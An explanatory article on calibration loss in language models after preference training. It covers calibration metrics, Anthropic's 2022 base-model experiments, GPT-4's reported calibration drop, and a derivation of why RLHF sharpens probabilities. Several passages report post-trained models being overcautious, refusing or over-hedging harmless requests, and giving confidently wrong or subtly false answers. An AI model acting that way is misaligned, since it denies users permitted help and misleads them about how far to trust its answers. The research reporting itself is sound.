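# Calibration loss from preference training, as frontier AI developers report it

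## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely a predictor's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. The same standard applies to a large language model, which generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, and post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people like. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated but lost much of its calibration in post-training, and Anthropic had seen a similar effect in 2022.

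### Calibration and accuracy

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Of 100 answers at 80% confidence, then, about 80 should be correct. Overconfidence means that fewer are.

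Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, and it is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to double-check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

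The same paper compares two models that are each right 90% of the time, only one of which gives its mistakes lower confidence, and calls this difference calibration. That is a little loose by the paper's own definition, because the other model could put 90% confidence on every answer and also be calibrated. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A useful confidence signal needs both calibration and discrimination.

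### Where the confidence comes from

Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question this is simply the probability of the letter B, say. For a longer answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $x$, it is a product,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before token $t$. Since a product of many probabilities shrinks with length, researchers often take its $n$-th root. Free-form answers bring a further difficulty: "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same answer, but they split the probability between them. For this reason Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a paper from Anthropic, relied on questions with visible lettered options, where each answer is a single token.

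Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in its output when a prompt asks for it, either as a number or in words such as "almost certain". The remaining signal is behaviour, meaning whether the model hedges its answer or abstains by declining to answer or replying "I don't know". Most users see only the text, so they can judge the model's confidence only from these two signals.

A model's token probabilities can be calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, because the two are produced differently. Token probabilities are the model's own distribution over text. A stated "95" is text drawn from that distribution, and the model may produce it because "95" is common in that position. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on knowledge questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Google's Gemini 3.1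 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of the items and was right on 79% of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 95 more often than any other number, and 85% of those answers were right. Dai and Wang suspect that round numbers are frequent in the training text and therefore probable in the output. In two open-weight models, they found that more than 90% of the probability for the stated number was on multiples of five, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

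Stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than answer probabilities, though. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on models that had been through post-training. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.024, against 0.078 for its answer probabilities. On a set of science questions, Anthropic's Claude 1 had a higher error for stated confidence (0.265) than for answer probabilities (0.216). Most of these models did not expose token probabilities, so the paper estimated answer probabilities coarsely, by drawing ten answers and counting how often the most common one came up.

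The comparison between signals also depends on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its token probability. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Across five open models and four datasets, the choice of prompt reversed which signal had the lower calibration error in 8 of 20 settings. These were mostly small models giving short answers, with a check on models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest commercial systems. Still, to interpret a claim that a model "is calibrated", readers need to know which signal the researchers measured and under what prompt.

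Some research looks for the cause of poor calibration inside the network. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence lie at right angles, so either can vary without the other. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads an accuracy estimate from the model's internal state and moves the stated confidence towards it, which substantially lowers calibration error. If that result holds up, the model already contains some information about its accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out.

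### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort answers into bins by confidence and plot the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large departure from the diagonal may come from only a few questions.

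Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number and weights each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 24 are right. The first group has an accuracy of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1; the second has an accuracy of 0.6 and no gap at all. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

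The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. If an answer's true chance of being right is $r$ and the model puts it at $p$, the expected score is $(p - r)^2 + r(1 - r)$. Only the first term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p = r$, so the expected score is lowest when the model reports the true chance. A measure with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not one, because a model can bring it to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

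### Why the bins matter, and what AUROC leaves out

The binning in the worked example did not distort the ECE because each group had its own bin. If 28 of the 40 answers at 0.6 were right instead, the model would be underconfident in that group and overconfident in the other, and the ECE with separate bins would be 0.10. With all 100 answers in a single bin, the two errors would nearly cancel. Average confidence would be 0.78 and accuracy 0.76, giving an ECE of 0.02.

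Adding bins does not solve the problem, because with few answers in each bin the measured accuracy is mostly noise. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, without assumptions about the data, no estimator of a squared version of the measure is guaranteed to converge on the true value.

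ECE is more sensitive to the choice of bins when a model repeatedly states the same few confidence values. For one set of GPT-5.2 answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each hold the same number of answers. Another of their tables gives 0.07 for what appears to be the same condition, so the spread is more trustworthy than any single figure. Kim and Kang, however, found that changing the estimator shifted their comparisons by less than 0.03, about a tenth of the shift from changing the prompt.

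ECE is also computed differently across papers. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins of equal count. Tian and colleagues describe squaring the gap within each bin. ECEs from different developers' reports are therefore hard to compare.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures something else. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the confidences enters into it, so AUROC measures ranking, or discrimination, and is indifferent to whether the numbers are true. The 100 answers from the worked example, with 72 right in all, show how the measures part company when only the confidences change:

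| Confidence on the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the original) | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 (corrected) | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |
| 0.72 on everything | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.271 | 0.62 |

The model that gives 0.72 for every answer has a better ECE than the original, although its confidence no longer carries any information about which answers to trust. AUROC alone can't distinguish the model that is nearly certain of everything from the corrected one. The Brier score penalizes both faults, but a single score doesn't show which one is present. Kim and Kang recommend reporting a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE, and the table gives a fair reason to do so.

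### Temperature scaling

If a model's probabilities are too extreme across the board, a simple repair exists. Before a model outputs probabilities it computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each option $k$. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before converting to probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}.$$

Setting $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, a $T$ above 1 flattens them, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. For two options with logits 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88 at $T = 1$ and 0.73 at $T = 2$. Temperature doesn't change which option is the most probable, so accuracy stays the same.

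Guo and colleagues chose $T$ on held-out examples with known answers. This reduced the ECE of one 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. Kadavath and colleagues applied the same adjustment to one of Anthropic's post-trained models. The method also works to a degree on stated confidence. On science questions, Tian and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of GPT-4's single-guess confidences from 0.201 to 0.084.

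A single temperature cannot correct both errors in a model that is overconfident about law and underconfident about arithmetic. Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out examples used to fit the temperature resemble the questions the model will later face, and Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted under one prompt does not carry over to another.

### Why pre-training favours calibrated probabilities

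In pre-training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a passage of text. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss is close to 0 when that probability is near 1, and large when the probability is near 0.

If a phrase continues with one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and a model gives the first word probability $q$ and the second $1 - q$, its average loss is $-(0.7 \ln q + 0.3 \ln(1 - q))$. The loss is 0.76 at $q = 0.9$, 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, and 0.61 at $q = 0.7$, which is the minimum. Overconfidence raises the average loss because the model incurs a large loss in the 30% of cases where the second word appears. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, and Guo and colleagues cite the general result for classifiers that expected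 loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Next-token prediction is classification with a very large number of classes, so the result applies to it too.

This result describes the ideal minimum, which real training can miss. The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied also used log loss but were still overconfident because they had excess capacity. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further just by raising its confidence.

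A base model that has learned the frequencies of human writing is calibrated about what people write, which may not be true. If most documents repeat a myth, the model gives the myth most of the probability. Experiments have shown that good next-token probabilities can yield good probabilities on exam questions, but Kadavath and colleagues found that this depends on the model's size and the question's format.

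### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model further on example prompts paired with good responses. The loss is normally still log loss, but the text is a small, carefully chosen sample.

In preference training, which comes next, raters (people or other models) compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. In the most common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgments to train a reward model to predict which answer raters would prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Many developers add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that must pass tests, and reward the model for correct results. The order varies, and some developers repeat or mix the stages.

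Instruction tuning still trains the model to match a distribution of text. In both kinds of reinforcement learning, the reward in its plain form depends on the answer the model produced, not on whether the model gave that answer an accurate probability. Tian and colleagues note that this encourages the model to concentrate probability on the preferred answers.

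## The first two reports: Anthropic in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023

Anthropic and OpenAI both ran early side experiments on whether preference training harms calibration. Anthropic reported its results in July 2022, in one short section of a long paper about base models, and OpenAI followed in March 2023 with two charts in its GPT-4 report. Most of the early evidence on how well base models were calibrated comes from the rest of Anthropic's paper.

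### Anthropic's base models on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues studied whether a language model can identify which of its answers are right. They treated this as a precondition for honesty, since a system that can't do this can't report its confidence faithfully. Their four base models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Anthropic had pre-trained each on 850 billion tokens of text, about 10% of it computer code.

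The multiple-choice questions came from five sources. BIG Bench is a large collection of tasks contributed by many researchers, and MMLU is the 57-subject exam that OpenAI later used for GPT-4. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a common falsehood as the answer, LogiQA tests logical reasoning, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. The prompt labeled each option with a letter, and the researchers read off the probability the model gave each letter.

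In this format the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA and on LogiQA, which was difficult for them. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case. Zero-shot calibration, measured with no solved examples in the prompt, was already good, and adding five examples (few-shot prompting) improved it further. The researchers drew these examples at random from the test itself, so the examples showed the model both the format of the task and what its questions were like. A model doesn't get this help when someone asks it a single unfamiliar question.

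Calibration depended heavily on the answer format. It was worse when the model had to write out its chosen option in full, as BIG Bench requires by default, than when it chose among lettered options. Even with lettered options, calibration was fairly bad on some of the larger BIG Bench tasks. Across the tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, so a model could be weak on a subject and still give accurate probabilities for its answers.

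Anthropic's 2022 calibration charts include the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong, but its expected calibration error (ECE) uses only the option the model rated most probable. This matters for the comparison with GPT-4. Anthropic notes that counting every option would have made the ECE smaller.

### "None of the above"

A lettered list helps the model a good deal because one of the options is certain to be right, so the model can compare them without judging whether any is true. To remove this help, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". The resulting question makes sense in the vast majority of cases on MMLU, but it can be ambiguous elsewhere.

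When "none of the above" was one of the options, accuracy fell substantially and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Neither five nor twenty solved examples fixed this, which surprised the researchers. Good calibration on a list that includes the right answer therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration when every suggestion might be wrong, as is usually the case with open questions.

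The models did better when they judged one answer at a time. For each question, the researchers took the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked the model whether each was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on the BIG Bench questions in this form, but overconfident at the extremes.

### P(True): judging its own answers

The true-or-false format also works on answers the model wrote itself. Kadavath and colleagues let the model answer a question freely, then put the question and the answer into a new prompt and asked whether the proposed answer was true. They called the probability the model assigned to "True" P(True). They did not tell the model in the prompt that the answer was its own.

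They tried this on five kinds of task:

- TriviaQA, the set of trivia questions;
- Lambada, in which the model supplies a missing word in a passage;
- arithmetic;
- GSM8k, a set of school mathematics word problems;
- HumanEval, in which the model writes short Python programs that must pass tests.

These judgments are harder than the earlier ones because a model's own wrong answers are by construction ones it rates as plausible. The researchers confirmed this by having models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Models of all sizes were best at judging answers from small models.

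Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually lay near 50%. On arithmetic, for instance, almost all answers received a P(True) above 50%. The largest model's P(True) still separated right answers from wrong ones quite well. Adding twenty solved examples improved calibration much more than it improved this separation.

Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question before asking about one of them also improved the results. The model can then take into account, for example, that four attempts agree and one differs. The improvement was significant on the short-answer tasks and smaller on GSM8k and HumanEval, where answers are long. Combining the five attempts with twenty solved examples gave the best Brier score on every task.

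Kadavath and colleagues also compared the accuracy of answers with a P(True) above 50% to that of all answers. The selected answers were right much more often, and the gap widened as the models grew. The team concluded that a model's ability to check answers improves faster with size than its ability to produce them. This was encouraging because the larger models' answers were also harder to check.

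The researchers point out that some of the Brier scores need careful interpretation. A small model gets almost every programming problem wrong, so it can get an excellent score by giving every answer a P(True) of about zero. If 2% of its programs work, this approach scores about 0.02 without identifying which programs work.

### P(IK): predicting whether it can answer at all

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, how likely the models were to answer correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know".

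Anthropic sampled 30 answers from the model for each question and marked them right or wrong. If 20 were right, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". Anthropic then added an output to the network, separate from the one that predicts the next token, and trained it together with the rest of the model on these labels using log loss. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means it directly rewards accurate probabilities, so the best possible output for this question is 20/30, or 0.67.

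The researchers also considered training the model to express this estimate in words, by answering the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. They hoped this version would carry over to new tasks when the model was given a few examples, but early experiments showed no major gains. They set it aside but thought it was worth trying again later.

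On trivia questions outside the training set, P(IK) was very well calibrated for the larger models. It did less well on other kinds of question. The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model, trained either on trivia alone or on all the tasks except GSM8k. AUROC measures how well P(IK) separates the questions the model can answer from those it can't. A question counts as one the model can answer if more than half of its 30 answers were right.

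| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

A model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, at 0.928, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the model that had also trained on arithmetic. It could tell easy sums from hard ones, but the probabilities it gave were inaccurate. On Lambada, the trivia-trained model's Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 0.5 would have scored, because it gave low values to nearly every question.

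GSM8k is the only test that neither version had trained on. The broader training improved both scores on it, but also made a mostly underconfident model overconfident. The Brier scores on this test look better than they should because the model got most of the problems wrong and gave them low values. This result matters for later attempts to train calibration because it shows that a model can learn to be well calibrated on one kind of question and still be poorly calibrated on another.

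P(IK) responded sensibly to information in the prompt, although the model had been trained on questions alone. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. P(IK) also rose as the model saw more of a correct hint for a mathematics problem. Misleading hints partly fooled the model, raising P(IK) by less than correct hints did, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

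Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is. They trained two 12-billion-parameter models of identical design on different mixtures of text. Model A correctly answered 650 trivia questions that model B got wrong, and B correctly answered 826 that A got wrong. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on its own set and 0.408 on B's, while B's was 0.477 on its own set and 0.409 on A's. Each model was thus about six percentage points more confident about the questions that it alone could answer.

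They also trained each model to predict its own successes and the other's. Starting from B worked better than starting from A for predicting B's successes (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the starting model made no difference for predicting A's (0.863 both times). They called the results "mixed but encouraging", which is fair. P(IK) appears to reflect mostly how hard a question is in general, with a small part specific to the model.

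Another possible signal of correctness is how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question many times. On trivia, the answers varied less when the model was right. On programming problems, this signal weakened as the models grew, because a stronger model writes many different programs that all work. Estimating confidence by counting how often the same answer comes up, as Tian and colleagues did for models whose token probabilities are hidden, is therefore more reliable for short factual answers than for code.

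### The preference-trained model and its temperature

All the results so far are for base models, which few people use directly. In section 3.3, a single paragraph with one figure, Kadavath and colleagues describe what they call a quick experiment on models after preference training. They plotted calibration curves on three of the tests for models that Anthropic had trained from the same base models, using RLHF, to be helpful and harmless.

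The calibration curves looked very bad. This did not surprise the researchers, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5, the same value for all three tests, largely repaired the calibration.

The size of that number gives an idea of what had happened. Suppose that a base model has accurate probabilities $p_k$ for the options, and that preference training multiplies every logit by 2.5. The new probabilities are then

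$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{2.5}}{\sum_j p_j^{2.5}}.$$

With two options, multiplying the logits by 2.5 raises a probability of 0.6 to 0.73 and 0.8 to 0.97. The model gives the same answers, but with far too much confidence. Dividing the logits by 2.5 restores the original probabilities.

Real preference training may not act this neatly. Adjusting the temperature can bring an average curve close to the diagonal even if training also changed some probabilities in other ways. Still, one temperature worked on three different tests, which is good evidence that much of the damage was a general sharpening. This fits a result from an earlier Anthropic paper on RLHF, in which preference-trained models taking a gender bias test scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

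The temperature repair gave Kadavath and colleagues hope that good calibration could survive some forms of training after pre-training, but they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort it in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. The errors might differ from subject to subject, which a single temperature can't correct, or the model might lose a distinction between good and bad answers, which no temperature can restore. They also listed as limitations that preference-trained models would not be as well calibrated and that some of their methods might work less well on them. They didn't test P(True) or P(IK) on such models.

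The experiment was also limited to three tests with lettered options, the format that suited the base models best. The researchers do not explain how they chose 2.5. If they tuned it on the same questions they plotted, the correction would look better than it was, but only slightly, because they would have fitted a single number to three tests.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI announced GPT-4, then its leading model, in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) warns in its limitations section that the model can be confidently wrong and may fail to double-check its work when it is likely to make a mistake. The report adds that the pre-trained model was highly calibrated and that post-training reduced its calibration.

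Figure 8 of the GPT-4 report contains two reliability diagrams for the same subset of MMLU. For each question, OpenAI took the model's probability for each of the four options A to D, sorted these probabilities into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The left-hand chart, labelled "pre-train", shows the base model, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. The right-hand chart, labelled "ppo", shows the post-trained model, with an ECE of 0.074, about ten times as high. PPO stands for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. OpenAI wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

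Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. OpenAI's warning about confident mistakes and Anthropic's use of a temperature above 1 to improve calibration both suggest overconfidence.

The two values can be compared with each other but should not be compared with the ECEs in other papers, because counting all four options usually makes the error look smaller. For example, if a model puts 90% on one option, splits the remaining 10% equally among the other three, and is right on 80 of 100 questions, its ECE is 0.10 when only the chosen option counts. When all four count, the 100 chosen options still have a gap of 0.10, but the 300 others have an average probability of 0.033 and are right 6.7% of the time, a gap of 0.033. Weighting by the number of options gives an ECE of 0.05.

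This makes the post-trained model's 0.074 larger than it may appear. The base model scored 86.4% on the full MMLU exam. A model that always put 100% on one option and was right 86.4% of the time would have an ECE of only 0.068 by the method that counts all four options. Either the post-trained model scored below 86.4% on the subset, or it was underconfident on some questions, or OpenAI calculated the printed number in another way. The caption doesn't give the size of the subset, the prompt or the formula, so readers can rely on the direction and rough size of the change but not much on the third decimal place.

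### Accuracy and truthfulness over the same training

Post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated but no worse at answering questions. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to both the base model and the model after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that post-training did not substantially change the model's ability.

Scores on some individual exams rose or fell by large amounts that the averages do not show. The microeconomics score fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, and the score on a chemistry olympiad exam rose from 51.7% to 63.3%. But these changes amount to only four of 30 questions in microeconomics and seven of 60 in chemistry. Changes like these would be expected by chance.

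The exam comparison used different questions from Figure 8 and a different procedure, in which the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. Still, it makes a general loss of knowledge an unlikely explanation for the tenfold increase in ECE. It seems more likely that the model retained about as much knowledge as before but its probabilities no longer reflected that knowledge.

Truthfulness improved during the same training. TruthfulQA includes questions such as whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, where the familiar saying is the wrong answer. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but the model after RLHF did much better. OpenAI notes that it did not check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain could come from memorization.

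If the gain is real, it is consistent with the loss of calibration. Raters who prefer true answers can push the model away from the familiar sayings that pre-training made probable, and the same pressure can make the model more confident in all its answers. Raters can therefore improve a model's answers while making its probabilities less useful for deciding when to believe them.

### What the GPT-4 charts leave open

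OpenAI measured calibration at two points, before any post-training and after all of it. The label "ppo" shows that the second model had been through reinforcement learning, but OpenAI also describes extra safety training prompts, additional data for supervised fine-tuning, and rule-based reward models. In these, GPT-4 classified answers by a written set of rules, such as whether a refusal was in the desired style, and the classifications provided an additional reward. The company withheld the details of its training method, citing competition and safety. The charts don't isolate the effect of any one step, and a third chart for the model just before reinforcement learning would have helped a lot. Anthropic's experiment has the same gap, because it compared base models only with fully preference-trained ones.

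The charts also cover only the probabilities of the letters, not the confidence GPT-4 would state if a ChatGPT user asked how sure it was. The two can differ, as they did for GPT-4 in Tian and colleagues' comparison, so the loss of calibration in Figure 8 doesn't show whether GPT-4 was good or poor at expressing doubt in words.

OpenAI did not report trying to restore GPT-4's calibration by adjusting its temperature. Anthropic's result makes it plausible that this would have repaired much of the damage, but GPT-4 was a different model with a different and undisclosed training process, and it may have had the heavier reinforcement learning that Kadavath and colleagues warned about. The published ECE can't settle this, because uniformly sharpened probabilities, which a temperature could correct, can give the same ECE as a mix of errors that it couldn't. A repair would also have been of limited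 use to the public, because rescaling requires the model's logits or at least its token probabilities, and people who used GPT-4 in a chat window saw neither.

These results may not generalize beyond MMLU, which has lettered options, one correct answer per question and academic subject matter. Anthropic's base models were best calibrated on such questions, and adding a "none of the above" option made their calibration worse. The low ECE of 0.007 for GPT-4's base model might therefore not hold for open questions. The test may also have put the post-trained model at a disadvantage, because it had been trained to hold conversations and a bare question that calls for one letter is an odd prompt for such a model. This mismatch could explain some of the gap between the two charts, since changing the prompt alone strongly shifted token probabilities in Kim and Kang's later experiments. I expect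 it explains only part of the gap, because Anthropic found a similar loss in its own models, but OpenAI's charts can't rule out a larger share.

### Hedging and overreliance

OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card* alongside the report to cover the model's risks and the company's safety work. The card discusses the wording of GPT-4's answers and how much users trust the model. Its abstract lists convincing but subtly false text among the main problems.

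The card treats this as a cause of overreliance, which it defines as users trusting and depending on the model too much, so that they miss mistakes and supervise it poorly. OpenAI judged that GPT-4's errors were often more convincing than those of earlier GPT models, because GPT-4 could write in an authoritative tone and could place a false statement among detailed, accurate information. The second reason is itself a calibration problem, because if one of ten statements in a paragraph is wrong and all ten sound equally certain, a reader can't tell from the tone which one is wrong.

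OpenAI reported that GPT-4 still tended to hedge its responses, and that some of the company's early studies suggested this caution could encourage overreliance. Users who see a model qualify its statements may trust it to be careful and check its work less. OpenAI added that GPT-4 did not always admit its limitations accurately, as its hallucinations (fluent statements that are untrue or have no basis) showed. The company also expected that users might pay less attention to hedges and refusals over time.

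The argument depends on whether the model hedges mostly on answers that turn out to be wrong. A model that writes "I may be mistaken" after every answer helps readers as little as one that gives every answer 72% confidence. If the hedges fall mostly on wrong answers, they are useful, and trust in the model's caution is partly deserved. OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4 did not hedge this selectively, but the company published no figures on how often hedged answers were wrong or how often confident ones were right. It described the studies of users only as early ones, so the worry about trust is reasonable but has little evidence behind it.

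In the main report, OpenAI also wrote that after RLHF its models could become too cautious on harmless requests, refusing them or hedging excessively. It attributed undesired behaviour of this kind to gaps in the instructions it had given the people who rated answers. The system card's section on social bias also mentions "inappropriate hedging behaviors".

The same post-trained model could therefore be too sure of its answers to multiple-choice exam questions and too hesitant in conversation. Raters reward or punish the tone of the text, and the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters change only as a side effect. To correct the tone, OpenAI changed what it rewarded, using its rule-based reward models and a refusal policy that was stricter about prohibited requests and more open to safe ones. It also collected training data to reduce hallucinations. The report describes no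 comparable step for the probabilities in Figure 8.

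## Why preference training changes a model's probabilities

Pre-training penalizes a model whenever its probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text, but preference training does not. The usual objective in preference training is simple enough that we can calculate how the probabilities should move.

### The objective and its optimum

RLHF normally starts from a model that has finished instruction tuning. Write $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ for the probability this starting model gives to answer $y$ on question $x$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the same probability in the model under training, and $r(x, y)$ for the reward model's score. If developers maximized the reward alone, the model would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

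$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

The best possible $\pi$ follows in two steps. Define

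$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting that into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, where the new probability is proportional to the old one times $e^{r/\beta}$. Real training only approaches this optimum, but the optimum shows the direction in which training moves the probabilities.

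Mathematicians call this operation exponential tilting. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use it in an Apple paper, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, to explain why base models are calibrated. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no tilt from a certain simple family would lower its log loss there. These tilts raise or lower the probability of the model's top answer by an amount that depends only on its confidence. For example, a model that is right on 60% of the questions where it has 70% confidence could lower its loss by reducing the probability of its top answer on those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that such simple improvements rarely remain after pre-training, which is plausible, but they prove only weaker versions of this assumption. Preference training tilts the probabilities to raise the reward, and its objective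 has no term for log loss on the true answers.

### A truthful reward still produces overconfidence

Suppose a starting model is calibrated and, on some group of questions, always gives its four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Its first choice is then right on 60% of these questions, its second choice on 20%, and so on. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of style. The model can't tell the questions in the group apart, so only each option's average reward matters, and those averages are also 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

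Now take $\beta = 0.2$, an illustrative value that comes from no developer's training run. The first option's probability is multiplied by $e^{0.6/0.2} = 20.1$, the second's by $e^{1} = 2.72$ and the other two by $e^{0.5} = 1.65$. The products are 12.05, 0.54, 0.16 and 0.16, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.93, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01.

After training, the model puts 93% probability on an option that is still right 60% of the time. Because the reward was always accurate, this overconfidence came from rewarding the answer regardless of the probability the model gave it, not from biased or careless raters. Sharpening the probabilities does increase the reward. When the model samples its answers from them, it gets 57% right, up from 42% before training, because it less often picks an option it already rated as unlikely.

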